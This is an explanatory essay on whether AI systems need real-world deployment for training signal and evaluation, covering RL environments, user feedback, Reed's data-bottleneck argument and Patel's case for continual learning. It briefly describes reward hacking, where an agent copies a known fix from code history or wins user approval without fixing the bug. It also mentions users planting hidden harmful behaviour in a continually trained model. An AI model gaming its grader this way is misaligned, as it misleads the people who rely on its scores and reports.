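# Real-World Use as a Source of Training Signal and Evaluation Targets for AI

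## How models are trained and tested, and where real use comes in

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code and commands to other software, one small piece (a token) at a time. Which token comes next depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. A training signal is any information a developer uses to adjust them, such as a score, a correction or an example to copy. Developers also need evaluation targets, which are measures they try to improve and use to choose between versions of a model. They can write, buy or generate much of this material themselves, but they get some of it from deployment, which means making a model available for real work by people or organisations outside the lab. Researchers disagree about how much has to come from deployment. The answer affects how far AI systems could improve other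 AI systems inside a lab that has little contact with outside users.

### From predicting text to doing tasks

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. The text itself supplies the correct answers, so this stage needs text and computing power but no users or raters. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at this stage. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush's name and then went on to state governors, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

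Developers then train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and after that on human preferences. People, often paid contractors, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Its scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries things and training adjusts it towards what earned a higher reward. These stages use far less data than pretraining. InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the RL stage. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, most of them written by other models, and about a million preference pairs. Lambert doesn't settle how well the preferences of hired raters match what users want.

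The newest stage replaces the rater with a program. A verifiable reward is a score that a computer can calculate, for example by running tests on code or comparing a number with the known answer. Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO, a common algorithm, subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward, so training makes the successful attempt more likely (+0.75) and the other three less likely (−0.25 each). If all four succeed or all four fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time. As the model improves, fewer of these problems remain useful for training.

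To train a model on work that involves tools, the developer has to build an RL environment where the model can practise. As a running example, suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and an engineer there gives the bug to an AI agent, a model that can edit files and run commands. To turn this bug into a practice task, a developer needs a copy of the shop's code from before the fix, software to run it, an instruction, and a grader, which here is a test that fails while the bug is present and passes once it is gone. The task is replayable, meaning the agent can start from the same point a hundred times in parallel.

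Such tasks have become a large business. Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people in the trade for the research group Epoch AI, and heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task and around $300,000 for a faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a product manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several labs, said that RL made up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. The main thing the replicas lack is the customer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. This is one reason their company, the code-editor maker Cursor, also trains on live use.

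### Tests and Goodhart's law

An environment can also serve as a test if the developer keeps it out of training. Labs work to raise their scores on some tests from week to week and hold others back as a check, and Lambert points out that outsiders cannot know which are which. Test questions leak into training data through the web or through users who paste them into chats. The Tülu 3 team searched popular training sets for text that matched standard tests and found questions from several, including a mathematics test. Tests also become less useful as scores near 100%, because the questions models still get wrong are either very hard or mislabelled. A lab with users can also run an A/B test, serving two versions of a model to different people and comparing what happens.

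Even a clean, fresh test can mislead once people optimise for it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control, an idea popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training exercises and does badly on new ones of the same kind. An over-optimised model improves at what the score measures, even on new exercises, but the score doesn't exactly match what the developer wanted.

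The extreme case is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. An agent given the double-charging task might search the code's later history and copy the real fix, a trick that one of Barber and Denain's interviewees described. Goodhart's law also applies to data from real use, because a user's approval is itself a proxy, and a model can learn to win it without fixing the bug.

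### Problems and judgements

A developer needs a supply of problems and a way to tell whether an answer is good. The debate about real use often conflates these needs, but either can be met without the other. A company's open bug reports describe real problems, but most come without a test. A proof checker can check any proof written in its formal language, but it doesn't supply theorems worth proving. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) is an essay against the idea that automated AI research would quickly yield superhuman ability in every field. Reed argues both that labs lack a source of problems and that an isolated lab could not tell whether its models were improving at a skill. A lab that is short of problems may be able to generate more, but extra problems do not help if nobody in the lab can recognise a good answer.

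Real-world data come in several kinds, and most of them meet only one of these needs.

| Kind of data | In the double-charging example | What it supplies | Delay | Cost to the developer | What it fails to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | "Some customers are paying twice, please fix" | Problems | None | Low once there are users | Whether any answer was good |
| Explicit ratings | A thumbs-up on the agent's reply | Judgement | Seconds to minutes | Low, but few people rate | The reason; what silent users think |
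| Implicit feedback | The engineer keeps 40 of the 60 changed lines | Judgement | Minutes to hours | Low, plus software to track edits | Whether keeping means approval or haste |
| Follow-up messages | "It still happens when a card is retried" | Judgement, often with a correction | Minutes to hours | Low to collect, more to sort | Faults the user has not noticed |
| Full records of work with tools | Every file opened, command run and test result | Method and context | None once the session ends | Storage, and consent to hold private code | Whether the repair was right |
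| Later outcomes | The shop adopts the change; double charges stop | Judgement of the result | Minutes to years | Access to the customer's systems | Which step mattered; what another repair would have done |
| Outcomes recorded without any AI | Engineers' own past repairs, and whether the faults came back | Problems and judgement | None for past events | Low where records are public | What the model's own actions would have caused |

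Developers can use real requests to decide which tasks to train a model on. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents. The most common specific request was to explain existing code (18.2% of prompts), while debugging made up 12.1%. A developer who built only bug-fixing tasks would miss most of that work. However, the programmers all opted into public logging of their sessions, so they may not be representative of other programmers.

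Explicit judgements from users are usually scarce. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DRIFT* that only 1 to 3% of users give explicit ratings, and that those who do tend towards extremes. Users' behaviour provides more plentiful evidence, but it is harder to interpret. In the SWE-chat sessions, 59.4% of the agent-written code ended up in what programmers saved to their projects. The share was higher, at 65.0%, where the agent had written nearly all the code, but Baumann and colleagues do not treat this as a sign of quality because those users may have checked the code less closely.

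A follow-up message gives more information because it can name the fault. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model was told to answer YES or NO, added a sentence, and got the reply "I said YES or NO only." The paper's method compares how probable each word of the first answer is with and without that complaint in the model's context, then trains the model away from the words that the complaint made less likely.

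Not every complaint about a model's answer applies to other users. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to sort criticisms from real conversations, and it classified 47.9% as applicable to anyone asking the same question. The rest were specific to the user, such as one who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it had to be vegan. The widely applicable complaints seemed to contain information that the model lacked. A large model resolved 70% of the users' complaints when it tried to improve its answers without seeing them, and 89% when it saw them. The size of this gain is uncertain because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic scoring of the real conversations, but a more controlled trial with deliberately planted errors also showed a gain. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang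 and Choi (2025) found that training on such feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Full records show how the agent got to its answer. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) gathers 635,886 agent sessions from public projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. The visible product of a session is usually a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. The log also shows which files the agent read and what it did when a test failed, which the pull request does not. The collection contains no private code, and the shop's code is presumably private.

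Later outcomes often don't settle whether the work was good. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) followed 8,106 bug-fixing pull requests from AI agents. Maintainers merged 65.0% and closed 26.1% without merging. The researchers read 326 of the closed requests and found that in 22.1% of them another change had already dealt with the bug, while 9.2% had lapsed through inactivity. A model that learned to treat every closed request as a bad answer would therefore learn the wrong lesson from nearly a third of those 326. A merge can also be a poor sign of quality, because some requests are merged with little time for review. Among pull requests meant to speed software up, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports a median time to merge of 0.03 hours, or under two minutes, for agents' work and 2.65 hours for people's.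 Outside software, outcomes take longer to arrive and are noisier. A court may take a year to decide a case, and the quality of one AI-drafted brief is a small part of why a client wins.

Live outcomes have another drawback for RL. The algorithm above learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem, but the shop will put only one repair into service, so nobody finds out how the other three would have performed.

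Forecasting escapes this, because a prediction seldom changes the event. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, generated 5,120 yes-or-no training questions from dated news articles, had a model give probabilities using only what was public at the time, and scored it on what then happened. With *p* for the stated probability and *y* equal to 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not, the reward was

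*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*).

The penalty for a 90% forecast is about 0.1 if the event happens and 2.3 if it does not, which discourages false confidence. On 293 separate questions written by people, the model's Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, fell from 0.247 to 0.179 after training. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the untrained model was barely better than that. The trained model also beat one seven times its size, which scored 0.211.

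The events took days or weeks to resolve, but the researchers used past events, so they did not have to wait. They also needed no customers. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) extends the approach to a model that searches for its own evidence, using over 2,100 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. Both cases show that real-world data need not come from deployment. They also cover a narrow skill, since the models learned to predict events but not to bring them about.

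### What is in dispute

Deployment also differs from internal use, in which a lab uses its own models, often unreleased versions, for its own work. If the double-charging fault were in the lab's own billing system, its engineers would produce requests, complaints, logs and merged repairs without any outside customers. But this data would mainly cover the work that labs do, which includes a lot of software and research and little nursing, litigation or running a shop.

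One question is whether data from deployment is necessary, or whether purpose-built tasks, simulations, public records and internal use can take its place. If it is necessary, a second question is which abilities require it. Someone could consistently hold that it is necessary for negotiating a contract but not for proving theorems.

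## The case that broad ability requires deployment

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, thinks AI systems need deployment to become good at almost every kind of work outside software. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, from May 2026, he argues against the forecast that AI systems that can do AI research will build ever better successors and soon become superhuman at everything, perhaps before they have left the lab's data centres. Three days before the essay appeared, Clark (2026) estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there was at least a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Later that year, Christiano (2026) went further in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warning that automated research could soon produce billions of agents better than the best humans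 at almost everything.

The essay leaves open whether AI will automate AI research. Reed objects to the next step in the argument, that skill at AI research would lead to skill at curing Alzheimer's disease or running a large company.

### Practice, and the data to practise on

Reed starts from the claim that models get good at the tasks they practise, rather than having a single general intelligence that improves every ability as it grows. As evidence that their abilities are uneven, he notes that models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while still being far from able to practise law. He also cites Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments and says each one takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to correct one observed failure in a leading model. He reasons that if skills transferred easily between tasks, labs would not need to buy a separate environment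 for each skill.

That inference is weak, because a lab would pay for practice aimed at a known weakness even if much of the benefit spread to other tasks. The purchases therefore aren't evidence of how much spreads. Reed allows that RL may generalise better than he thinks, but says he would have expected the labs to demonstrate it by now.

Reed also claims that labs have little for their models to practise on. The web has text about nearly every occupation, but Reed distinguishes text that describes a task from text that performs it. For example, there is plenty of strategy advice online for the card game Dominion. A model trained to predict that advice learns to write convincing advice, because its training doesn't depend on whether the advice wins games. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead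 of chess.

Code is different because writing the text completes the task. A model that correctly predicts the lines that stop the online shop's double charging has fixed the bug. GitHub holds an enormous number of such fixes, but Reed points out that there is no equivalent for closing a start-up's funding round. He is also fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. He describes his general claim about missing data as partly a guess.

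Reed's account would predict the automation of mathematics, which Christiano treats as a precedent for AI research, because a written proof is itself the work. But a lot of office work that produces documents falls between mathematics and drone warfare. Contracts, court filings and company accounts are texts that perform a task, and many are public. The web mostly lacks the drafts and phone calls that led to them, and any sign of whether they served their purpose.

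People who expect fast progress often reply that models will need less data as they become more sample-efficient, meaning that they learn more from a given amount. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a Transformer news article on Reed and his critics, gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, on a tiny fraction of the driving data that the robotaxi company Waymo needed. Reed doubts that developers have improved sample efficiency much, since better data seem to account for most of the measured gains. His more basic answer is that efficiency multiplies the data a lab already has, so it can't help where there is none. He guesses that without the internet, even with today's talent and computing power, coding models would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make the same progress, and he thinks most kinds of work now lack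 a comparable source of data.

The arithmetic is right, but the amount of data is probably not zero. Reed himself qualifies the claim, adding that the data do not exist "at least not in a form that companies can readily feed" to their models. Investors' inboxes contain step-by-step records of thousands of funding rounds and their results. Those records are private and messy, and if a lab could get only a few hundred of them, sample efficiency would matter a great deal. The argument works only for tasks with no usable records anywhere.

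### Why not simulate the rest?

Reed has two objections to a lab manufacturing the missing practice itself. The simpler one is that the lab could not tell whether the practice was working. He cites a finding, which a later section examines, that project maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written code that automatic graders had accepted. He then imagines a future model, Claude 8, trying to make its successor better at winning the US presidency, with only a test to measure that ability. The scores would rise, but nobody in the data centre could tell whether the ability had risen too. This is the "Goodhart singularity" of the title, in which an isolated lab keeps improving its scores while its models gain little ability that carries over to the outside world.

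Reed's remedy is real use, on the grounds that voters and customers are ultimately the only test that counts. Later evidence gives the worry some support. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on real work than benchmark-based forecasts implied. But those companies learned this from internal use, without needing customers to test the systems.

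Real use does not remove the problem either. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training always leaves a model short of the objective its developers intended, however well they specify it, because the model can only approximate the ideal behaviour, learns from a limited sample, and stops training before reaching the best solution. These limits would remain if the objective were a customer's satisfaction. A paying customer is usually better evidence than a test score, so this part of the case shows that deployment makes Goodhart's law less damaging, but not that deployment is the only way to do so.

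Reed calls his other objection more fundamental and more speculative. He suspects that some data are created only when people interact, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not produce them. Suppose the online shop wants an agent to set the price of a new subscription. There is no record of what customers would pay, because nobody has offered it to them and most have never thought about it. They will decide when they see the offer, based partly on what rival shops charge that week. Reed's own example is Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game of war and shifting alliances. He spends weeks preparing a strategy for each game, but the other players make it useless within about five minutes.

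### Dispersed knowledge

Reed calls this a Hayekian point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). A planner who knew everyone's preferences and all the available resources could work out the best use of those resources by logic alone. But no planner ever has those facts, because they exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces of knowledge held by separate people.

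Much of this is what Hayek called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper earns a living by knowing which vessels are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about opportunities that will be gone next month. Hayek thought such knowledge could not reach a planner as statistics, because statistics lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter. Prices convey the relevant information instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users all over the world economise on it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

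If a lab takes the planner's place, this looks like a strong reason to doubt that it could learn how the economy works from inside a data centre. But Hayek's argument differs from Reed's in one important way. Hayek is describing knowledge that already exists but is scattered, and he even allows that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the same solution as the price system. Reed says that the data do not exist anywhere until the market generates them. That is closer to the view of Ludwig von Mises, whom Reed credits in a footnote with making the point first. In a 1920 essay on socialist planning, Mises argued that if nobody buys and sells machines and raw materials, they have no prices, so a planner cannot compare what different projects would cost.

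The difference matters because a lab can seek existing knowledge without deploying anything. It can hire the estate agent, interview the shipper or pay both to record their working days. Hayek's objection to statistics also applies less to a model that can read a firm's raw orders and emails rather than a summary table, although someone still has to provide them.

A second gap separates Hayek's conclusion from the one Reed needs. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot", who has the local facts. An AI agent working inside the shop would be on the spot. It could read the shop's sales records and its rivals' prices on the day it set the subscription price, much as a newly hired manager would. Dispersed knowledge is therefore a reason to think that a model needs local information when it acts, but not that developers need that information when they train it. To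 show that developers do need it, Reed has to add that a model cannot become good at picking up local facts unless it has practised in many real places. This may be true, but it is a claim about machine learning that Hayek's economics can't settle.

### Work that changes as AI arrives

Reed takes another argument from Herbie Bradley, whose posts on X he names as an earlier source of his general view. Bradley suggests that the mix of tasks in the economy shifts in response to AI. If so, a lab that doesn't deploy its models will struggle to prepare them for the tasks that come next.

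If agents took over the shop's routine bug fixes, its engineers would spend their days checking the agents' repairs, deciding which to deploy, and resolving conflicts when two agents change the same code. Recordings of engineers at work a few years earlier would show very little of this work. Hayek made a related point when he wrote that economic problems arise only because things change.

Bradley's suggestion strengthens the case because it gives a reason, which the rest of the argument doesn't, to doubt that archives and recordings can substitute for deployment. Both show work as it was before AI changed it. But the suggestion doesn't imply that every lab must deploy. The new work appears once anyone's AI is in use, so a lab could pay to record engineers at a firm that uses a rival's models. The new tasks may also resemble the old ones, since checking an agent's repair may not differ much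 from checking a colleague's. Reed offers the suggestion in a footnote as a possibility and doesn't estimate how quickly the mix of tasks changes.

### What the exceptions give away

Reed grants several exceptions. Coding is the clearest, along with some marketing, communications and legal work, because a company such as Anthropic does this work itself and so is its own customer. He thinks Google's internal data may be an especially important resource. He also accepts that a lab could rebuild parts of the economy for itself, for example by opening factories and having the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. He expects this to be so slow and expensive that the lab's progress would still depend on how involved it was in the real economy.

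In the factory example, the workers need not use any AI, so the lab would be gathering records of real work without deploying a model to anyone. The same is true of the forecasting models described earlier. If such cases count as exceptions, the remaining claim is only that models need data from the real world. That is easier to defend than the claim that they need deployment, but a lab with enough money could get this data without any outside users.

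The coding exception causes a different difficulty. AI research is largely coding, and labs do it in-house, so the essay's argument mostly doesn't cover the activity that the forecasters expect AI to automate first. Reed has since tried to extend the argument to AI research. He told Transformer that a shortage of data would slow its automation too, since research draws on skills that nobody has written down, such as judging which experiments are worth running, keeping a huge computing cluster going and manufacturing the chips for it. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, the first months of recordings would not work, and that such setbacks would add up to several years.

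Reed may be right about the delay, and some who disagree with him about its length accept part of his reasoning. But except for chipmaking, the skills he lists belong to people who already work at the labs. Transformer also quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, as saying that few experts are good enough to design them. Wider deployment would not obviously relieve this shortage of specialists.

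The case that deployment is necessary is strongest for abilities whose success depends on how other people respond to the AI's own actions. Records of past negotiations between people do not show how a buyer behaves on learning that the seller is a machine. A lab could learn something by paying volunteers to bargain with its model for real money. But it could hardly stage a price war among hundreds of firms that have all handed their pricing to agents, because the firms' behaviour would depend on the agents and on each other. Even for these abilities, deployment is necessary for training only if a model could not learn what it needs in its first weeks on the job.

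For most other work, the steps support the more modest conclusion that deployment is a good and often cheap source of problems and judgements. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay sceptical of sudden leaps in AI progress, makes roughly this case, arguing that deployment helps pay for training, yields useful data and shows where current models fall short. All of this could be true even if an isolated lab could eventually do without deployment.

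Reed's claim often appears alongside another, about AI's effect on the economy. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) argues that no milestone inside a lab will suddenly put everybody out of work. This could be true even if a model had learned to do every job without being deployed.

### The reply from learning algorithms

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is the most detailed answer to this line of argument. It distinguishes between a trained model and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is no use at Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both games when it was run afresh on each. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, began as a tool for processing text and now also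 handles images, sound and the control of robots. So even if Reed is right that abilities come from practice and transfer badly, it doesn't follow that an isolated lab would make no progress. Its automated researchers might never learn to run a shop, but they could find an algorithm that learns to do so from as little experience as a person needs.

Reed anticipated this reply. To find such an algorithm, he says, researchers would have to judge which of two candidates learns better, and that requires a varied set of real problems, which an isolated lab lacks. He adds that evolution had such a set when it produced human learning. MBI Deep Dives' *Automation's Asymptote*, an investment newsletter that praises the essay, describes the same circularity.

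Forethought draws the opposite lesson from evolution. Natural selection shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, but that learning also turned out to work for string theory. A lab would have an advantage over evolution because it could deliberately measure transfer. Its researchers would develop a learning technique on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics. They would then test it on very different ones, including World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and antiquated government computer systems, as well as a few physical tasks. If the technique failed to transfer, they would revise and retest it. Success across such different tasks would be good evidence that the technique could transfer to other unfamiliar tasks.

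Forethought has the better argument on the narrow question of testing. Comparing two learning algorithms takes far fewer real tasks than training a model on everything, and every existing lab has access to some real tasks. The forecasting researchers needed only a few hundred questions to show that their training had worked. Noisier skills would need more trials, which would be impractical for winning presidential elections because they happen only every four years, but most jobs produce results more often.

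It is less clear whether anyone will find the algorithm, and Forethought's examples give limited help. AlphaZero could play as many games of Go as it liked because a computer can apply the game's exact rules. Transformers learned to handle images from very large datasets. In both cases the method carried over to a field where data were already plentiful, while the reply depends on a method that works where data are scarce and messy. Self-driving cars are a less encouraging precedent. Transformer cites a case study by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that a development path like AlphaZero's took decades on the road instead of hours, because safety and practical constraints limited how fast each version could learn. Humans do learn from scarce and messy data, so it is possible, but that doesn't show how long automated researchers would take to work out how.

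Forethought accepts that a lab which had automated its own research would begin with no data on how to do most jobs, and it finds it plausible that missing data will also delay the automation of research itself. To get data on other jobs, it suggests recording people at work. If a thousand people in an occupation filmed themselves and their screens for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. Jobs that only one person does would take longer, because the AI would have to learn by following that person around. On these assumptions, Forethought guesses that AI could learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the burst of progress in the lab, whereas Reed expects the need for data to delay this for years.

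## The case for models that learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, agrees with Forethought that AI lacks a good enough learning method, but like Reed, he expects broad ability to come from deployment. Reed thinks labs have too little data on most kinds of work, while Patel thinks their customers produce such data all day. He thinks labs waste it because one person's working week yields only a little messy data, and today's models can't learn much from that.

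### What a new employee can do

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten at tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and unlike his human editors, they did not improve with practice. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions became useful after he had rewritten the first few paragraphs, but the improvement did not carry over to the next session.

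Models behave this way because developers freeze the weights at release. A model can use whatever is in its context window (the text it can take into account at once) during a session, and a product can save notes for later sessions, but neither changes the weights. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then handing written advice to the next beginner. He doubts that any amount of advice would let a beginner play Charlie Parker. He wants continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience gathered after release.

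In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that training in advance can't easily replace learning on the job, because so much of a job is specific to the workplace. He recalls a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. Patel thinks this reply ignores the cost. The biologist's lab would need one training run for the way it prepares its slides and another for its next peculiar task, while a human assistant could learn both on the job.

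### Tasks that nobody can repeat

Labs hope to work around the problem by training models on millions of tasks with verifiable rewards. If this made models good enough at learning within a session, they might manage unfamiliar jobs without any change to their weights. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel doubts that such training can cover most work, because it requires tasks that can be replayed as well as reliably scored.

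His example is computer use, in which an agent operates websites and ordinary software. A developer can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item from an online marketplace, yet progress in computer use had been much slower than in coding or mathematics. The developer can copy the online shop's code for as many agents as it likes, but it can't send a thousand of them through the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. It therefore needs a costly replica of the site.

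Computer use is an imperfect test of the argument because Patel mentions other possible causes of the slow progress, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining and the length of video, which takes about a million tokens per hour. He also expects rapid improvement once models can themselves write faithful copies of websites.

Elections, lawsuits and new businesses are harder to simulate because they depend on how other people react. Nobody can rerun a campaign to test whether one speech mattered, and by the next election the voters and the issues will have changed. Patel asks what RL environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson.

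Even in deployment, a model can't replay an election. If the candidate lost, today's RL would have to spread that single result across thousands of decisions. Deployment can supply experience, but it only helps a model that can learn a lot from very little, which is why Patel cares so much about sample efficiency.

The argument also assumes that practice on replayable tasks won't carry over well enough to these other kinds of work. Patel calls this an open empirical question, and his evidence for it is thin. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that models trained on short contexts may get worse when they run on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skill at short tasks may not extend to long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it.

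### Many jobs, one model

If someone found a suitable learning method, an agent fixing the double charging at the online shop might learn over a week that the payment system retries failed cards and that the finance team wants a warning before any refund. Other copies would spend the week in law firms and hospital offices. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra, suggested to Patel that such agents could then bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches.

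One model would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel thinks it might quickly become superintelligent even without further progress in algorithms, a possibility he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He also thinks the present arrangement wastes computing power, since he estimates that labs use 30 to 50% of theirs to run models for users, which currently does little to improve the models.

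His main candidate for moving lessons into the weights is on-policy self-distillation. One copy of the model has the whole working session in its context, and another copy attempts a task without it. Training moves the second copy's predictions towards those the first would make. This requires no test or score at the end, but the model must have learned the right things during the session. It also provides feedback on every token, while ordinary RL may give one reward for a week's work. *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, 2026) presents the method as a way to keep learning from real data that nobody designed for training.

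Patel also suggests, more speculatively, that a model could build a simulation of its workplace and practise there. He cites EfficientZero, a game-playing program. It plays dozens of simulated games for every real step, so it would probably beat a human novice after each had spent two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game. He accepts that a shop is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the RL pioneer Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so agents must keep correcting their approximations from experience.

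If the developer updates a copy that only the shop uses, the shop gets a better agent but the lab's main model doesn't improve. Deployment becomes the main source of AI progress only if the lab can pool lessons from many customers in the model that everyone uses. Pooling is harder. Training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Lessons can also conflict, since another shop's finance team may want refunds to go out without delay. A pooled model might also reveal one customer's confidential information to a competitor. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, Patel admits to glossing over the difference between updating one customer's copy and pooling. He thinks pooling may be technically harder but says, without giving an argument, that researchers will solve it "in due time".

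The drawback of private copies is the cost of running them. A provider keeps its chips busy by using one set of weights to answer many requests at once. Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, runs efficiently only when generating more than 2,400 pieces of text at the same time. One person with a private set of weights might need over a hundred times as much computing power for the same output, so full private copies would mainly suit large organisations. A cheaper option is to leave the shared weights alone and train a small set of extra ones for each customer. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that this works for small updates but not for larger changes in skill.

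### Release dates, rivals and safety checks

If models learned mainly from use, a lab that kept its best model to itself would miss out on experience that its competitors could gain. Patel points out that Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June. Anthropic's *Release notes* date the launch of Claude Fable 5, a "Mythos-class" model, to 9 June. Under continual learning, a rival with a somewhat worse model could have used those four months to catch up. That would make the isolated lab in Reed's essay less likely, unless its models could learn nearly as much from the lab's own work as from customers.

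Patel also predicts that the leading lab would pull further ahead, because the best model would attract the most demanding work and learn the most from it. Customers would also find it harder to leave, since replacing a model that had spent months learning a firm's business would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one. Labs could then charge more. They might also subsidise firms that let them train on sessions with the model, or withhold their best models from firms that refuse.

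He contrasts this with the present, when in his view switching models takes no effort. His example is a programmer who starts a project with OpenAI's Codex and finishes it with Anthropic's Claude Code. That is plausible for a coding tool but wrong for many models that companies have built into their own products. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by the news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of these, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system during the past year while keeping the application around it. Within that group, 70% said the swap had taken at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% who said more than a month, and only 13% said it had taken almost no effort. For 45%, the company either had to rework the application after performance dropped or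 went back to the old model.

The technology chief of Box, a file-storage company, told Marshall that engineers tailor their software to one model and then find that its replacement behaves differently. PayPal has cut back on customising models with its own data, partly because it would have to repeat the work for each new one. Continual learning would add to the work that many firms already face when they replace a model. However, the survey question covered any replacement, including a newer model from the same supplier, so the results don't measure the difficulty of leaving a supplier. A model that improved in place might spare a firm some of these replacements but tie the firm more closely to its supplier.

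Safety checks would have to change as well. Many proposals for regulating AI assume that a developer finishes training a model, tests it and then releases it. If the weights changed every day, the test results would soon describe a model no longer in use. Patel concludes that governments shouldn't lock in rules now, and that monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense than a check before release. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), Stephanie Chan similarly warns that many methods of evaluating and aligning models assume a single, static model.

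Quarterly inspections would leave a large gap, since each would cover only one of about 90 daily versions. Patel himself worries that users could plant hidden harmful behaviour in a pooled model. A lab could close the gap by testing each daily update before customers receive it, so continual learning may make pre-release checks more frequent instead of obsolete.

### Notes, long memories and diminishing returns

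Some people doubt that models need to change their weights to learn on the job. New employees often take six months to become useful, and a large enough context window might hold a record of those six months. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make a simple form of continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

Patel answers that this takes too much memory. Llama 3 70B, an older open model, needs 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, so a million-token record of one customer's work would occupy 320 gigabytes. Pretraining compressed 15 trillion tokens into the model's 70 billion 16-bit weights, or about 0.075 bits per token, 35 million times less than a token takes in context. Patel acknowledges that researchers already have ways to shrink these records, so he relies more on a second argument, that compression is useful in itself because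 people get better at a job by keeping a few lessons and forgetting the details.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Patel gave up on notes too soon. If a few corrected paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could start every session with a collection of such paragraphs. If a coding agent undoes an improvement because its summary left out the reason, someone can write the reason in the code itself. Patel's saxophone analogy doesn't persuade Mowshowitz either, since he is confident that with enough attempts he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone. He adds that employers invest heavily in training people, but hardly anyone has made a comparable effort with a model.

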